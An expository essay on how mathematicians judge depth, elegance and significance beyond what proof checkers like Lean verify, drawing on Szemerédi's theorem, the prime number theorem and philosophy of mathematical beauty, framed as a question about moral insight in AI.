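# Judgments of depth, elegance and significance in mathematics, and what they suggest about moral insight in AI

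## What do mathematicians judge that a proof checker cannot?

Besides checking whether a proof is correct, mathematicians judge whether a theorem is deep, whether a proof is beautiful or explanatory, and whether a problem was worth solving. A computer program can check correctness once someone writes the proof in a formal language. There is no agreed procedure for answering the other questions, although mathematicians rely on the answers whenever they choose a problem, referee a paper or award a prize.

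### Theorems, proofs and what a checker certifies

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true but nobody has yet proved. A proof derives a statement logically from things mathematicians already accept, and a statement that has a proof is a theorem. A definition fixes what a word means. For example, "A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself" is neither true nor false, though it may be a good or bad choice of definition.

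Published proofs usually skip steps that an expert can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Writing such proofs used to be slow: the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now do much of the work of translating proofs into formal ones, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

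A proof checker is a program that verifies formal proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program at its core, checks every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running proofs through several other checkers as well, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the distribution of primes, appeared in November 2026, Lean users turned to a checker that Breitner had just written and that had itself been formally verified.

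A successful check shows only that a formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions. Axioms are the assumptions a proof starts from, and Lean records which ones each proof uses so that people can audit them (The Lean Language Reference, *Axioms*). People also need to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

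Somebody therefore has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. This is often easy for an expert, and two experts who disagree can go through the definitions line by line. Other disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the statement and the proof.

### One theorem, two proofs

Adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The theorem is that the sum of the first n odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), always equals n².

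One proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction, which means proving a claim for 1 and then showing that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. NRICH, a mathematics site for schools, publishes a version by a pupil in Muscat. For n = 1, the claim is 1 = 1². If 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k², then adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to both sides makes the right side k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². Since the claim holds for 1, it therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

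The other proof is a picture, which historians attribute to Nicomachus of Gerasa, around 100 CE. It starts with one dot. Adding 3 dots in an L around two sides of it makes a 2-by-2 square, and adding 5 more in the same way makes a 3-by-3 square. An L around a square with k dots on each side needs k dots along one edge, k along the other and 1 for the corner. That makes 2k + 1, the next odd number, so the first n odd numbers of dots form an n-by-n square.

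Lean cannot check a drawing, so someone has to translate it. One way is to label each dot with its row and column numbers and group the dots by the larger of the two. Exactly 2k − 1 dots have k as their larger label, and these form one L. Each of the n² dots belongs to exactly one L. Lean would accept this argument and the induction alike.

Readers tend to value the two proofs differently. For the induction, someone has to guess that the sum is n² before the algebra can confirm it. The picture shows the square directly, with each odd number added as a new edge. Philosophers often use dot diagrams like this as examples of explanatory proofs, which show why a theorem holds as well as that it holds.

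It is less clear how different the two proofs are. Sangwin and Tanswell argue in *Developing new picture proofs* that the growing square and the induction step rest on a single idea, (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which would mean the proofs differ mainly in presentation. But they also tried an informal test on themselves. Working separately, each took the same new picture, in which the odd numbers form zigzags, and tried to express its central idea in algebra. They produced two substantially different proofs and concluded that form and content may not be so easy to separate. A reader then noticed that Sangwin's version worked only for even n. Lean would have rejected the proof because of that gap, but it cannot judge whether the two versions contain the same idea.

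The evidence about how people rate proofs of this theorem is also messier than the example suggests. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis describe a 2024 experiment in which undergraduates compared several proofs of it. The students could tell the proofs apart on a range of subjective scales. Yet they gave similar answers whether asked about rigour or insight, which philosophers regard as quite distinct, so they may have been reporting something closer to a general liking. Sangwin and Tanswell report that adding two sentences to another picture of the theorem, which fits four staircases of dots into one large square, significantly changed how much it helped students to understand. In two experiments that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos report in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, both research mathematicians and successful undergraduates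 found a visual argument more persuasive when text described the image.

### The judgments left over

Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which they would have little reason to do if they cared only about truth. Atle Selberg won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, partly for a new proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Others had already proved the theorem in the late nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) cites the case as evidence that mathematicians value "purity", meaning a proof that stays within the concepts of its own subject. It also lists depth, simplicity, fruitfulness and beauty among the qualities they look for.

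Judgments of depth, elegance and significance are unverifiable evaluations, meaning judgments of quality or worth that no agreed procedure can settle at the time they are made. Mathematical taste is skill at making such judgments about problems, definitions, results and proofs. These judgments concern different things but are easy to confuse.

Mathematicians apply the word "deep" mostly to results. They call a theorem deep when it reveals hidden structure or connects parts of mathematics that had seemed barely related, though they dispute exactly what depth is. They find beauty, or elegance, above all in proofs, and judge it by how a proof strikes someone who follows it (though the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought that talk of beauty was really talk of understanding). Whether a proof is explanatory depends on how it relates to its theorem, so one theorem can have both an explanatory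 proof and an unexplanatory one. The significance of a problem or result is how much it matters to the rest of mathematics or to its applications, so even a tedious proof can establish a very significant result.

Choosing definitions is perhaps the least visible of these judgments. Lean would accept a definition that counted 1 as a prime, because it breaks no logical rule. But 6 could then be written as a product of primes as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way would need an exception. Mathematicians leave 1 out for reasons like this, judging how well a concept organises the theorems that use it.

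Working with a checker may improve people's judgment here. Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people who formalize mathematics come to understand it better, and that this understanding is the content of the formal text they produce. Even if people gain this understanding by writing for a checker, its kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

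### What could settle them

Some of these judgments are partly predictions, so later evidence can bear on them. One example is the judgment that an idea is fruitful, meaning that it tends to yield further results. The idea behind the growing square is fruitful in this sense. Sangwin and Tanswell trace it to a general theorem about differences, which gives a test for whether a formula correctly sums any given sequence. In another proof, the first n odd numbers are written in a row, with the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each of the n columns totals 2n, so the two rows together total 2n² and a single row totals n². This method works for any list of numbers that increases in equal steps. Sangwin and Tanswell had found no general theorem for the zigzags or the four staircases. Someone may still find one, and it would count in favour of the idea. Failure is harder to interpret, because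 waiting can't show that an idea will never lead anywhere. Even a clear success may not confirm the original judgment, since a person who called the idea deep may have meant something other than that it would be useful later.

Other judgments have only the agreement of experts behind them. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) showed 38 mathematicians pairs of arguments drawn from nine that solve the same cubic equation, and asked which of each pair better explained why the result holds. They used the 760 answers to score every argument. When they repeatedly split the judges into two random groups and scored the arguments separately for each, the average correlation between the groups' scores was .947, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The visual argument came eighth, which counts against treating pictures as model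 explanations, as some philosophers do, although one picture of one equation is a small sample. The proofs were very simple, and the researchers suggest that agreement might fall for harder or more specialised ones. Still, it is hard to say what could show that the panel's ranking was wrong, other than more mathematicians' judgments or a theory of explanation that would itself have to be tested against such judgments.

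Some disagreements about proofs may be impossible to settle. Suppose two mathematicians understand both proofs of the odd-numbers theorem and know everything that has come of them. One finds the picture more beautiful, while the other prefers the induction for its economy. One of them may have better taste, or there may be nothing to be right about. The philosopher Isabel Hungerland pointed out that aesthetic terms don't clearly separate how a thing seems from how it is, which makes such disputes hard to settle. Kinnear and Inglis illustrate the contrast with a door, which can look solid but turn out to be flimsy. It is hard to see how a proof could look striking but turn out to be unremarkable, so a test would have little to detect.

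The boundary between these last two cases may depend on how mathematicians are asked. In an earlier study, 112 mathematicians rated a single proof against 20 adjectives and did not agree closely. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the format partly explains this, because people are more consistent when comparing two things than when grading one alone. They propose trying paired comparisons for beauty too.

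Even if the judges agreed perfectly, we would still not know what kind of property they were agreeing about. A property is objective when a thing has it whatever anyone thinks or feels. A two-kilogram stone weighs two kilograms even if everyone who lifts it guesses three. A judgment is intersubjective when the judges share it. People in Britain agree that jumping a queue is rude, but their agreement alone does not make the judgment true independently of them. A property is response-dependent when it consists in how suitable judges would respond to the thing. For example, a joke is funny if it would amuse people who understand it and have a sense of humour, so it can be funny even if an audience that does not speak the language does not laugh.

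"Intersubjective" describes how widely people share a judgment, while "objective" and "response-dependent" describe the property they are judging. Ten people with a good pair of scales will agree about the stone, but they may well agree about the joke too, so the figure of .947 cannot show whether explanatory value is objective or response-dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that proofs and theories have objective features that justify such praise, and that philosophers should try to identify them. One result of the cubic-equation experiment suggests otherwise. Two of the nine arguments were, in the researchers' view, mathematically the same and differed only in how much detail they spelled out. The shorter one scored 1.52 and the longer one −0.18, which implies that the judges would prefer the shorter about 85 times in 100, even though they had been told to ignore how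 a particular audience might receive an argument. If explanatory value depended only on the underlying mathematics, the scores should have been close. The researchers suspect that the extra detail got in the way of readers who did not need it, which would mean that explanatory value depends at least partly on how people respond.

AI systems have succeeded at proof, where a checker can detect their errors. Moral insight, as used here, means recognizing a correct or better-justified moral view, rather than only reporting what people already believe. If AI systems also came to judge depth, elegance and significance well, would that be a better precedent for moral insight? Or does mathematical taste draw on later results and expert agreement in ways that moral judgment cannot?

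## What makes a theorem deep?

Mathematicians began to praise results as deep in the early nineteenth century, in response to Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on number theory, the study of whole numbers. Gauss's successors agreed on which parts of this work were deep, and their reasons concerned structure, meaning how the parts of a subject depend on one another. French mathematicians, who tended to organise their work around problems, used the word less readily. The word has since become common. In *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem*, Arana (2014) found more than a hundred articles in one leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, that apply it to theorems, conjectures, questions, methods and much else, but they share no account of what it means.

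The best-known remarks on mathematical depth are in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), by the English number theorist G. H. Hardy. He pictured mathematical ideas as lying in strata, with the deeper ideas lower down and each idea linked to others in its own layer and in those above and below. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses nothing deeper than divisibility, so Hardy called the theorem very important but not very deep. He considered the theorem that √2 is irrational (no fraction of whole numbers equals it) deeper, because the idea of an irrational number lies below that of a whole number.

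Deep ideas in this sense are usually difficult, but Hardy distinguished depth from difficulty. He considered the irrationality of √2 deep, though no mathematician now finds it hard. He also thought that many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were essentially superficial, despite being hard to prove. He gave no test for deciding which layer an idea belongs to, and he doubted that saying more would help his readers.

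In 2015 the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* published a special issue on depth, which ended with its editors' *Afterword to Special Issue on Mathematical Depth* (Ernst, Heis and colleagues, 2015). *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng, 2020) describes several questions philosophers have asked in this debate: whether people agree on examples of deep theorems, whether those examples have anything in common, whether depth differs from fruitfulness, surprise, difficulty, beauty and so on, and whether it is objective or tied to human interests and abilities.

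### A game that everyone loses early

Arana's test case is a theorem that Endre Szemerédi published in 1975. It concerns arithmetic progressions, which are lists of numbers that go up in equal steps, such as 2, 7, 12, 17. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains it as a game for one player, who picks numbers between 1 and 10,000 and loses as soon as five of them form a progression. A player who picks 101, 1103, 2105, 3107 and 4109 loses, because these numbers go up in steps of 1002.

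A smaller version is easy to try. The player picks numbers from 1 to 9 and has to avoid progressions of three. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 are safe together, but any choice of six contains a progression.

Anyone who keeps picking numbers will eventually lose, and Szemerédi proved that even the best possible player loses early if the range is long enough. For any length of progression and any percentage above zero, however small, there is a number N such that nobody can pick that percentage of the numbers from 1 to N without creating a progression of that length. This holds even for progressions of 23 numbers and 0.1 percent, though N may have to be huge. In symbols, for every k ≥ 3 and every δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1, there is an N such that every subset of {1, …, N} with at least δN members contains an arithmetic progression of length k.

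Bartel van der Waerden had proved a weaker result in 1927. If the numbers from 1 to N are coloured with h colours, and N is large enough, then some colour contains an arithmetic progression of length k. Szemerédi's theorem implies this because at least one colour must cover at least 1/h of the numbers. It also shows that the colouring is unnecessary, since any set containing a fixed proportion of the numbers, however small, contains such a progression once N is large enough. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured this in 1936, and Erdős later offered $1,000 for a proof. Szemerédi won the prize, which several of Erdős's colleagues joked was less than the minimum wage for the work involved.

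### What its depth might consist in

Mathematicians widely call Szemerédi's theorem deep. Arana takes that judgment for granted and tests four accounts of what the depth could be.

Some mathematicians infer the theorem's depth from the people who worked on it, pointing out that at least four Fields Medalists made significant contributions around it. Arana calls an account of depth "genetic" if it defines deep theorems as those that sufficiently talented mathematicians prove. A mathematician's talent is a reasonable clue to a theorem's depth but a poor definition of it, because great mathematicians prove minor results too. If there is a good reason to admire these mathematicians' work, that reason would be a better criterion of depth than the admiration.

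On an "evidentialist" account, a theorem's depth depends on its proof. The number theorist Daniel Shanks considered a theorem deep if its proof takes a great deal of work, because it is long, complicated or difficult, or because it draws on branches of mathematics that seem irrelevant. Szemerédi's proof was so laborious that he printed a flow chart to guide readers through it, but it stays within combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), the theorem's own field. Hillel Furstenberg's proof of Euclid's theorem on primes is short, but it uses topology, which has no obvious connection to primes. Shanks's definition would put both kinds of proof in the same category, although the reasons for calling them deep must be different.

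Judging a theorem's depth by its proof also requires choosing which proof to look at. Furstenberg reproved Szemerédi's theorem with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and Gowers reproved it with Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. If a theorem is deep only when all its proofs are laborious, finding an easy proof would make Szemerédi's theorem shallow. But anyone could make a theorem deeper by inserting an irrelevant calculation if a single far-fetched proof is enough.

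In a more promising version, a theorem's depth comes from the variety of its proofs. Terence Tao compares the proofs of Szemerédi's theorem to a Rosetta Stone, because a mathematician who understands one of them can use that knowledge in the field of another. But counting a theorem's proofs requires knowing when two of them are really different, and Sangwin and Tanswell could not easily settle that even for sums of odd numbers. Lange (2015) argues in *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* that one proof of a theorem can be deeper than another because it gives a deeper account of why the theorem holds. He compares this with science, where the likeness between two apparently unrelated phenomena may be no coincidence because a common structure explains it. This helps to rank proofs of the same theorem, but it does not give a way to compare one theorem with another.

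Szemerédi's theorem has also led to much other mathematics. Ben Green and Tao used it to prove that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. One step of the original proof, now called the regularity lemma, became a central tool in theoretical computer science. On a "consequentialist" account, depth consists in this fruitfulness. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent axiom system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers undecided. Cheng similarly explains its depth by its influence, its fruitfulness and the way it unifies different subjects.

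Every theorem has endless trivial consequences, so a consequentialist about depth has to count only the important ones, and views of importance change. Results about conic sections, such as ellipses and parabolas, filled nineteenth-century textbooks but matter less now that algebraic geometry has absorbed them. Counting only deep consequences instead would make the definition circular.

Szemerédi said he wanted to prove that there is order in any chaos, though he called this a slightly pompous way of putting it. Arana calls this kind of account "cosmological", from the Greek word for order. On this account, a theorem is deep if its conclusion contains far more order than its premises. This fits Szemerédi's theorem very well, since the premise is only that a set contains a certain share of the numbers, and the conclusion is that it must contain progressions.

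This test fits other theorems badly. Andrew Wiles is famous for showing that elliptic curves, which come from certain cubic equations, arise from highly symmetric functions called modular forms. The older Eichler–Shimura theorem goes in the opposite direction, from modular forms to elliptic curves. Arana says both theorems are surely deep. But modular forms and elliptic curves cannot each be much more orderly than the other, so at most one of the theorems can pass the test. Arana also admits that he does not know how to measure order in a way that is true to mathematical practice. Cheng reports that Ernst and colleagues find each of Arana's accounts vague, subjective, or unable to pick out theorems that are obviously deep.

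### Deep concepts

Another way to study depth is to ask how mathematicians arrived at results they now call deep. Michel (2024) does this for number theory in *Mathematics and 'Depth'* and finds three recurring features: unpredictability, generality and fruitfulness.

Michel's example of something unpredictable is Pierre de Fermat's method of infinite descent, which Fermat described in a letter of 1659. Suppose that whenever a positive whole number has some property, a smaller one must have it too. Repeating the argument would give a sequence of positive whole numbers that decreases forever, which is impossible, so no positive whole number has the property. Fermat used the method to show that the area of a right-angled triangle with whole-number sides is never a square number. The idea is simple once explained, but nobody had proposed it before.

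Michel's main example begins with the fact that whole numbers factor uniquely into primes, but unique factorisation fails in some larger number systems. In the system of numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer ran into the same problem in a different number system. He restored unique factorisation by introducing "ideal" primes, which are not in the system but obey most of the usual rules of divisibility.

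The same trick works for 6. Suppose there are ideal primes P, Q and R, such that 2 factors as P × P, 3 as Q × R, 1 + √−5 as P × Q, and 1 − √−5 as P × R. Both factorisations of 6 are then the same product, P × P × Q × R, with the factors grouped differently.

Kummer gave rules for deciding whether an ideal prime divides an ordinary number, without first defining ideal primes. Richard Dedekind later replaced each ideal number with the set of ordinary numbers that it divides. Adding two members of such a set gives another member, and so does multiplying a member by any number in the system. Dedekind defined an "ideal" by these two properties, and the definition became a standard part of abstract algebra. Michel compares the definition's historical role in algebra with that of Leibniz's notation in calculus.

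Here the deep thing seems to be a concept more than any single theorem. Michel's features do not remove the earlier difficulties, since what counts as unpredictable depends on what people expected, and a consequentialist already struggles to say which fruits matter. Michel also discusses Dedekind's rival Leopold Kronecker, who wanted to unite number theory and algebraic geometry in a single subject. The project was so new that it took decades to understand fully, which Michel calls an infallible sign of depth. This is surely too strong, because badly explained work can also take decades to understand.

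John Stillwell, who contributed to the special issue, also turns to history. In a lecture on what "depth" means in mathematics, he traced a final proof back from modern times through the steps and mathematicians that preceded it, according to a viewer's blog post, *astro picture for the day / John Stillwell* (2014). The viewer found this a bit limiting. A long ancestry can't be enough to make a theorem deep, because even a minor corollary of a great theorem has a longer ancestry than the theorem itself.

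### Does depth belong to the theorem or its proof?

Hardy called the prime number theorem deep because of its proof, and other mathematicians later proved it differently, so it is a good test of what makes a theorem deep. The theorem is that the number of primes up to n is approximately n divided by the natural logarithm of n, with a percentage error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For n equal to a billion, the formula gives 48.3 million primes, about 5% below the actual count of about 50.8 million. At 10²⁹ it is about 1.5% too low.

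Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the theorem independently in 1896. They used complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. Complex analysis applies because the theorem is roughly equivalent to the claim that the Riemann zeta function is never zero on a certain line in the plane of complex numbers. Hardy thought the theorem much deeper than Euclid's because mathematicians had to use the modern theory of functions to answer a question about whole numbers.

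In a 1921 lecture, Hardy had gone further, saying that a proof of the prime number theorem not fundamentally dependent on the theory of functions seemed to him "extraordinarily unlikely". He said such a proof would show that mathematicians were wrong about which theorems "lie deep", and that they would have to rewrite the theory. In 1948, the year after Hardy died, Erdős announced that he and Selberg had found one. It used only the simplest properties of the logarithm, according to *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*. Mathematicians call such proofs elementary because they avoid complex analysis, though they are not simple.

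Hardy was wrong about the proof, and he seems to have been wrong about its consequences, since mathematicians did not cast the old books aside. Some hoped that the elementary proof would help them understand the zeta function, but its methods did not give the precise estimate of the theorem's error that they expected. Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, mentions that Alasdair Urquhart quotes Hardy's view in that issue, in a survey of what mathematicians have said about depth. Davis thinks we can only speculate about whether the new proof would have changed Hardy's mind, and notes that people have still argued that the classical proof is more interesting in many ways.

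It is more plausible that the theorem is deep because of its place among other theorems than because it needed complex analysis. It never needed complex analysis, so on the second view it was never deep, which is hard to believe. A proof can reveal the theorem's place without creating it. The distribution of the primes is connected with the zeros of the zeta function whichever proof one reads, though mathematicians established the connection through the analytic proof. Hardy's mistake was to infer that every proof must go through the lower strata because one did.

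Mathematicians nevertheless differ over how much they care about a theorem's proof. Michael Bode told Nautilus, in *Mathematicians Will Never Stop Proving the Prime Number Theorem*, that the prime number theorem had always been about the proof. By contrast, the logician Friedman (2014), in *Math Depth/Maddy*, values Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for the information in it, which is that certain consistent formal systems cannot prove their own consistency. He couldn't care less whether the proof is easy or hard, deep or shallow.

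### Can logic measure depth?

If depth matched some formal quantity, logicians could settle at least some disputes about it by proof. One candidate is the strength of the axioms that a theorem requires, which is the subject of reverse mathematics. Logicians start with a weak base system, roughly enough for mathematics that a computer could carry out, and look for an extra axiom that lets them prove the theorem. They then try to derive the axiom from the theorem. If they succeed in both directions, the theorem requires exactly that much strength.

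This ranking looks a little like Hardy's strata, with the stronger axioms lower down. It also ranks some striking results highly. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a natural statement about patterns in finite sets of whole numbers that is true but unprovable from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Until then, critics could dismiss the statements Gödel's method produces as artificial.

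In other cases the ranking is badly wrong about depth. The base system is strong enough to prove Euclid's theorem, the irrationality of √2 and the prime number theorem, so all three tie for last. A theorem from first-year calculus ranks above them, though few mathematicians would call it deeper than the prime number theorem. It states that if a sequence of real numbers keeps increasing but never passes some fixed bound, it approaches a limit. This theorem needs a stronger axiom because a computer can generate such a sequence term by term even when the limit encodes the answer to a question that no computer can solve, such as which programs eventually stop running.

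It can also be hard to tell how strong the axioms must be to prove a theorem, because the first proof may use far stronger ones than necessary. Lipton (2011), in *Infinite Objects And Deep Proofs*, asks whether important mathematical questions require infinite objects, and discusses Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in relation to Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem is shallower on this measure than the statement that Paris and Harrington found.

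The length of a theorem's shortest formal proof is a more precise candidate for a measure of depth than Shanks's idea of labour, but it doesn't seem to match what we call deep. Computers have calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π, and any known proof that the digit is correct would be enormously long, but nobody would call the result deep. Georg Cantor proved in a few lines that no list can contain every real number, and it would be odd to call this theorem shallow just because its proof is short. Given any list of decimals, one writes a new decimal that differs from the first in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, avoiding endings such as 0.4999…, which equals 0.5. The new number differs from every number on the list, so it cannot be on the list.

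A proof's length also depends on the axioms and earlier theorems it can use. Gödel observed in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, and once a theorem is in a library like mathlib, later proofs can cite it in a line.

### Is depth relative to us?

Depth could be objective even if no formal quantity matches it. The philosopher Penelope Maddy defends this view in *Defending the Axioms* (2011), where she tries to explain how mathematicians choose axioms for set theory, the usual framework for mathematics. Logicians have shown that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute some statements. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers.

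Set theorists have therefore looked for new axioms. According to Leng's *Critical Review of Penelope Maddy, Defending the Axioms*, Maddy observes that they defend their proposals as fruitful, unifying or illuminating, and she groups these merits as mathematical depth. But why should a fruitful axiom be true? If sets existed independently of mathematics, the truth about them might be messy and useless. Maddy answers that sets just are the things that set theory's methods are suited to finding out about, and that those methods respond to an objective "topography of mathematical depth". Only some of the logically possible systems of axioms lead to rich mathematics. She thinks one could equally well decline to say that sets exist, because the same facts about depth would support either way of talking.

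An obvious objection is that "rich" means rich by human standards. Tiles points out, in a review also titled *Defending the Axioms*, that Maddy leaves us to rely on a mathematician's trained sense of what is important, and not all mathematicians are equally fond of set theory. Tiles adds that alchemists and astrologers had a well-grounded sense of objectivity too. Friedman wrote to Maddy that he had found huge disagreement among mathematicians about how to evaluate mathematics. They mostly agreed, though, in admiring solutions to old problems that famous people had failed to solve, unexpected interactions between fields, and, increasingly, concrete problems.

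Depth may also be relative to what people know. Order is surprising only to someone who did not expect it, and a being that could see every consequence of the axioms at once might not find Szemerédi's theorem surprising.

The best reply is that people choose what they want from mathematics but not whether they get it. Kummer wanted unique factorisation, which somebody else might not have cared about. But when he tried to factor 47 in one of his number systems, the prime factors he needed did not exist, so he had to give up his original assumption and find a concept that worked. Similarly, mathematicians can lose interest in the primes, but they cannot change how the primes are connected with the zeta function. Hardy's error about the prime number theorem also supports this reply. His knowledge was limited, but there was a fact about whether the theorem needed complex analysis, and he got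 it wrong.

This works better for particular connections than for overall rankings. Two mathematicians could agree on everything that follows from Szemerédi's theorem and from Dedekind's ideals, yet disagree about which is deeper because one cares more about surprise and the other about unity. It is hard to see what further mathematical fact would show that either had the weights wrong. Maddy needs more than particular connections, since she hopes that depth will favour one way of extending the axioms over the others. Leng reports that Maddy allows that mathematicians may find several equally attractive extensions that contradict each other. The facts about depth might then be objective and still not decide whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

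## Is mathematical beauty in the mathematics or in the mind?

Depth seems to consist at least partly in how theorems connect, regardless of how anyone feels about them. Beauty looks more like a matter of feeling, yet many mathematicians talk as if they discover it. Hardy called beauty the first test of mathematics and thought ugly mathematics would not last. Erdős liked to imagine a book written by God that holds the best proof of every theorem, and his highest praise for a proof was that it came from "The Book".

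One of Rieger's favourite examples in *The Beautiful Art of Mathematics* (2018) is a geometric proof that √2 is irrational, which Tom Apostol published in 2000. If √2 were a fraction M/N, a right-angled triangle with two short sides of length N would have a longest side of length M. So there would be triangles of this shape with whole-number sides, and one of them would be the smallest.

In that smallest triangle, a circle of radius N centred on one end of the longest side cuts that side and leaves a piece of length M − N. A line drawn from the cut at right angles to the longest side meets one of the short sides and cuts off a small triangle in the far corner, with the same shape as the original. Its short sides have length M − N and its longest side has length 2N − M, because two tangents from a point to a circle are equally long. These lengths are whole numbers, which contradicts the assumption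 that the original triangle was the smallest, so √2 cannot be a fraction. The argument is a visual form of Fermat's infinite descent.

One view is that a proof is beautiful because it has certain features, such as the economy, unexpectedness and inevitability that Hardy listed, and that anyone who doesn't find it beautiful is missing something. Another is that beauty is response-dependent, like the funniness of a joke, so a proof's beauty consists in how it strikes people with suitable training. A third possibility is that readers are just enjoying how easily they take in the argument, and mistake that enjoyment for a quality of the proof.

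### Do mathematicians really mean beauty?

Rota thought that mathematicians agree about beauty as much as they agree about truth. In 1997 he argued that when they call a proof beautiful, they really mean that it enlightens them, so that they grasp its sense and don't merely follow its steps. He suggested that they avoid the word "enlightenment" because it comes in degrees. Rieger finds this suggestion somewhat implausible.

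Apostol's triangle fits Rota's link between beauty and enlightenment, since it makes the irrationality of √2 almost obvious. The second recursion theorem, roughly that a computer program can use its own code, is a harder case for him. Rieger reports the philosopher John Barker's observation that its proof is short and elegant but leaves it hard to see why the theorem is true. If elegance is a kind of beauty, this proof is beautiful without being enlightening. But mathematicians often reserve "elegant" for the way someone presents an idea, so Rota could reply that the proof is elegant but not beautiful.

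Counterexamples to claims about mathematical beauty tend to depend on the taste of whoever offers them. Rota argued that surprise is not enough to make mathematics beautiful. His example was the discovery that some high-dimensional spheres allow several incompatible versions of calculus, which astonished mathematicians but which, he wrote, no one thought to call beautiful. In 2001, however, Michael Monastyrsky described John Milnor's original construction of such spheres as beautiful.

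The philosopher Nick Zangwill holds that aesthetic qualities depend on sensory ones. Nobody sees or hears a proof as such, so he takes "elegant" to be a metaphor for "effective". He says a library can look as a library should and still work badly, but a proof that proves nothing can't be elegant. Rieger replies that if Zangwill were right about the senses, *War and Peace* would lose almost all its aesthetic value in translation. If elegance were only effectiveness, any two correct proofs of a theorem would be equally elegant. There may even be beautiful proofs that fail. Leonhard Euler first derived the result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6 by factoring the sine function as if it were an infinitely long polynomial. His argument was invalid as it stood because he lacked the results needed to justify this step. But the idea was good, and later mathematicians filled the gaps.

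Another philosopher, Cain Todd, suspects that praise for beauty is a disguised judgment of how well something serves knowledge. He argues that if beauty has an important connection with truth, it is hard to see what it adds to the assessment of a theory. But if the two are unconnected, he says, a theory could be beautiful and false, and it would be a mystery why scientists should care about its beauty.

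Rieger thinks beauty and truth can be connected without being the same. He borrows Peter Kivy's comparison of theories to paintings of real things. A good portrait has to be true to its subject, but many accurate portraits are dull. Mathematics can be true but dull too. For example, the first published proof that four colours are enough for any map required a computer to check 1,936 cases.

This answers Todd's dilemma but doesn't fully answer his suspicion, since he could say that beauty tracks some epistemic merit other than truth, such as understanding. Todd allows that a proof's aesthetic value might lie in how it conveys its content. Both sides think that mathematicians enjoy the way a good proof gets an idea across, and they disagree only about whether that enjoyment is the same kind as the enjoyment of music and painting.

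Angela Breitenbach, who develops some brief remarks of Kant's, argues that mathematical beauty lies in our response to a proof. On her account, we find a proof beautiful when we feel our own imagination at work in reaching knowledge. In Apostol's proof, for example, a reader has to picture the circle and notice the small triangle. Her account explains why surprise and understanding matter so much, but it allows only proofs to be beautiful. Rieger considers this a serious weakness, because mathematicians often call theorems beautiful.

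### Beauty as ease

The idea that we mistake ease for beauty comes from psychology, where the ease with which a person perceives, reads or understands something is called processing fluency. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that the more fluently people process an object, the more they like it.

In their theory, symmetry, clear contrast or earlier exposure makes something easier to take in, and this ease feels slightly pleasant. People notice the pleasant feeling but usually not its cause, so they attribute it to whatever they are judging. This can make a picture seem prettier or a claim more believable. For example, a drawing of a shovel looks prettier to people who have just read the word "snow", and aphorisms seem truer when they rhyme.

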